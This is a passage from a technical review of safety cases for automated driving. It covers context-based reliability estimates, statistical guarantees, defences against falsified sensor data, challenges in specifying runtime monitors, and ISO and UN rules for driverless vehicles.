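When the context is uncertain, the method splits each observation among the possible contexts according to their probabilities. If the car's software gives an 80% chance of clear weather and a 20% chance of fog, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a failure to the clear-weather record and 0.2 to the fog record. This simple split ignores that a miss is itself evidence of fog. If the detector misses 75% of people in fog and 35% in clear weather, the chance of fog after a miss is about 35%, not 20%. Over time, the split makes the two situations look more alike than they are.

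The method weights each situation's estimate by how often the situation occurs, then uses the overall figure and its uncertainty to update the safety argument. New evidence can come from silent operation or further tests. Engineers can then see whether a situation with poor results needs a better detector, more data or a ban on operating there.

The case study used an object detector and photographs of American roads. These are its results for detecting people:

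| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall success rate does not measure success in fog. Weighting the situations gave the same 65% as pooling all the photographs, but with 21 times as much uncertainty, because it accounted for how little evidence there was for rare situations. The estimate for fog is based on only 22 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 44%, and the range should be wider if several of them were in the same photograph.

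Rare situations also depend heavily on the starting assumption. The detector met one truck on a foggy night and missed it, which gives an estimated success rate of 33%, all of it from the assumption of 50% before any data. For people in fog, changing from a pessimistic to an optimistic assumption moves the estimate from 22% to 28%. (The text describes this as a change of roughly 3%.)

Mislabelled weather is a more serious problem than *CUBICS* suggests. The paper concludes that mislabelling mainly blurs the differences between situations and doesn't create false precision. But suppose 5% of the clear-day records end up in the record for fog at dawn or dusk. The method's own formula then raises the estimate for fog from 25% to 61% and lowers the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.008. The safety case would contain a confident and badly wrong claim about the most dangerous situation in the table.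 Someone should check the weather labels for rare situations by hand before relying on the figures.

The method has other limits. It counts a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same as one directly ahead, and it never discounts old evidence, even a detector's record from before an update. Ten conditions with three values each would produce 59,049 situations, most with little or no data. The paper leaves runtime monitors for future work, but developers could keep the same kind of records for them, showing how often the system fails in each situation and how many of those failures the monitor misses. Such records would have exposed the shared weakness in fog.

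### What a guarantee can cover

*CUBICS* calls its estimates "guarantees", but they summarize past results and could be wrong. Researchers disagree about whether learned systems can have stronger guarantees. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that existing methods can't provide them.

A proof that a neural network is correct needs a precise statement of correct behaviour, and nobody can write one for recognising a pedestrian. Modern networks are also too large for the available proof methods, which can handle only small networks or changes to a few parts of the input. Engineers can sometimes argue that a carefully written conventional program may contain no faults, but failures in neural networks are too easy to find for that argument to apply to them.

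Bensalem and colleagues propose statistical guarantees instead, which limit how often a system fails. They define a network's error as

G = the sum of O(x) over every input x that the network gets wrong,

where O(x) is the probability of meeting that input in use. Better training or a better network design can reduce part of this error. Another part comes from ambiguous cases, such as an image that two people would label differently, and more training on the same data can't remove it. Their proposal is to analyse the complete system as well as its learned components, and to work out how limits on the components' errors combine into a limit for the whole.

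The weak point of any such guarantee is O(x). In the fog example, the system fails ten times in 10,000 hours if a tenth of the hours are foggy. In a city with twice as much fog, the same system will fail 20 times, and the same monitor will miss 12 of those failures. *CUBICS* at least lets engineers see this dependence by changing the share of fog and recalculating.

A learned monitor is subject to the same objections as the network it watches, but it can be much simpler, so engineers can prove more about it. For example, they could prove that a logistic monitor with five inputs always raises an alarm when the software reports heavy rain and a pedestrian within 10 metres, but not that the software will report either one when it is there. Similarly, the proofs behind the Simplex architecture hold only as long as the measurements and the model of the vehicle are accurate enough. A safety case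 can use both proofs and statistical guarantees, provided it states separately what supports their assumptions.

### When someone falsifies the context

Statistical guarantees are least useful against an attacker, who can choose the inputs on which the system fails. Context can help expose an attack. Route Fifty's *Thwarting adversarial AI with context awareness* describes a project at the University of California, Riverside, on signs altered to make a vision system misread them. If the system reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the pedestrian crossing and street name beside it suggest a mistake, because speed-limit signs rarely stand at junctions. Checking for such inconsistencies improved detection by more than 20% over a method that ignored context. But the project's leader, Amit Roy-Chowdhury, warns that an attacker can also alter other parts of the scene so that everything appears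 to fit.

The same applies to measurements of nearby vehicles. *Design of Safer Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen and Shin, 2026) presents CADCA, a program that decides whether to follow the driver or the automation when some of the data may be false. Chen and Shin wanted to avoid giving either one fixed priority. In the original Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system had priority over the pilots but relied on a single sensor, and two aircraft crashed after that sensor malfunctioned.

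CADCA does not learn a model of the context. It uses physics to compare small, overlapping groups of measurements. Suppose the car ahead reports a speed of 20 m/s, but its reported positions are only 1 metre apart after a tenth of a second, which implies 10 m/s. If the positions agree with the radar, the speed is probably false. When several explanations are possible, CADCA reconstructs the scene for each one and checks both commands in all of them:

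- If neither command is dangerous in any reconstruction, the driver keeps control.
- If only one command is dangerous in some reconstruction, the car follows the other.
- If both are dangerous, the car follows the command that leaves more time before a collision in the likeliest reconstruction.

Chen and Shin tested CADCA in more than 15,700 simulated cases. When the attacker falsified only another vehicle's speed, CADCA blocked the command that would have caused a collision in at least 93% of cases in every type of scenario, and it never blocked a safe command. An earlier method reached about 55% at best. When all of the other vehicle's reported data were false but consistent with one another, CADCA succeeded in more than 92% of cases where the car ahead braked suddenly or another approached from the side. In lane changes and at junctions, the rate fell to between 42% and 64%, because the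 false reports contained no information about what the other driver was actually doing.

In a further test that also degraded the car's own sensors, CADCA oddly did better on lane changes with the worst sensors (72% to 94%) than with the best (50% to 67%). The percentages imply only 18 relevant cases per setting, so they are unreliable.

Chen and Shin also offer a proof that CADCA will detect any attack that does not alter all the data consistently. The proof shows only that at least one group of measurements must contain both true and false values. Such a group can still pass its check, for example if the false value is wrong by less than the permitted error, so the proof does not guarantee detection. Chen and Shin also acknowledge that an attacker who controls every source and keeps them consistent can escape detection. A safety case should therefore name the sources it assumes an attacker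 can't control, and treat any claim about manipulation separately from the rates of accidental failure.

### Why practitioners find monitors hard to specify

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for critical systems, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries, and identified 17 challenges in six groups.

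Four interviewees could observe only a model's inputs and outputs, in one case because the supplier would not disclose the details for commercial reasons. Without knowing how a model fails, engineers can't easily say what a monitor should look for. Five interviewees had trouble choosing a measure or a limit for it. For instance, they might require high confidence without knowing how confidence relates to correct behaviour. One functional safety manager said, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?"

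Hardware also limits the monitor, because a car's computers have little spare capacity and the monitor must not delay the software it watches. A fault in that software must not disable the monitor, so the monitor may need separate memory and protected communication.

One developer objected that, in the common practice of leaving the model unverified and relying on a conventional monitor, "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead", and argued that safety should come from the two together. The earlier figures support this. Suppose a safety case allows at most two unflagged failures in 10,000 hours. If the system fails ten times in that period, the monitor can miss no more than 20% of the failures, and a shared blind spot would invalidate the case. If the developers first reduce the system's failures to three, even a monitor that misses 60% of them leaves only 1.8 unflagged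 failures. A sensible rule is therefore to recalculate the safety case with the highest miss rate the evidence can't rule out, and to improve the driving system if the result is unacceptable.

Ten interviews can't show how common these problems are. The study is from January 2023, and some of the interviewees' complaints about missing standards are now out of date.

### What standards require of monitoring

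The interviewees mostly discussed ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions of a car's electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera works as designed but glare obscures its view. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Their options include better sensors, redundancy and fail-safe mechanisms such as emergency braking. A contextual monitor could also be one of these measures, though it is easier to justify for known hazards because developers can test it on them.

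ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) is a specification for AI in series-production road vehicles. According to its official summary, it describes the properties that developers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The summary does not mention a requirement to fit a runtime monitor. The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft includes the design of metrics and thresholds, which was one of the interviewees' main difficulties. ISO has already marked the document for revision.

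In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the automation must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their tests and simulations are credible, record safety-relevant data in the vehicle, and continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, emphasises that the rules centre on the safety case and don't prescribe a single performance measure. According to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case, safety management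 and monitoring in service.

UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called the text a draft regulation and said it would not bind countries that objected or chose not to apply it.

"Monitoring" in these rules mainly means collecting data on vehicles in service so that the manufacturer and the authorities can judge their performance over months. A contextual monitor must recognise a danger within seconds, and none of the duties that UN News lists requires one. A manufacturer that includes one in its safety case must justify it with evidence, as it must every other part of the case. The data from vehicles in service could supply the most important missing figure, the share of the system's own failures that the monitor misses.

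San Francisco's power cut showed why a safety case that treats each car separately is not enough. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs (2026).
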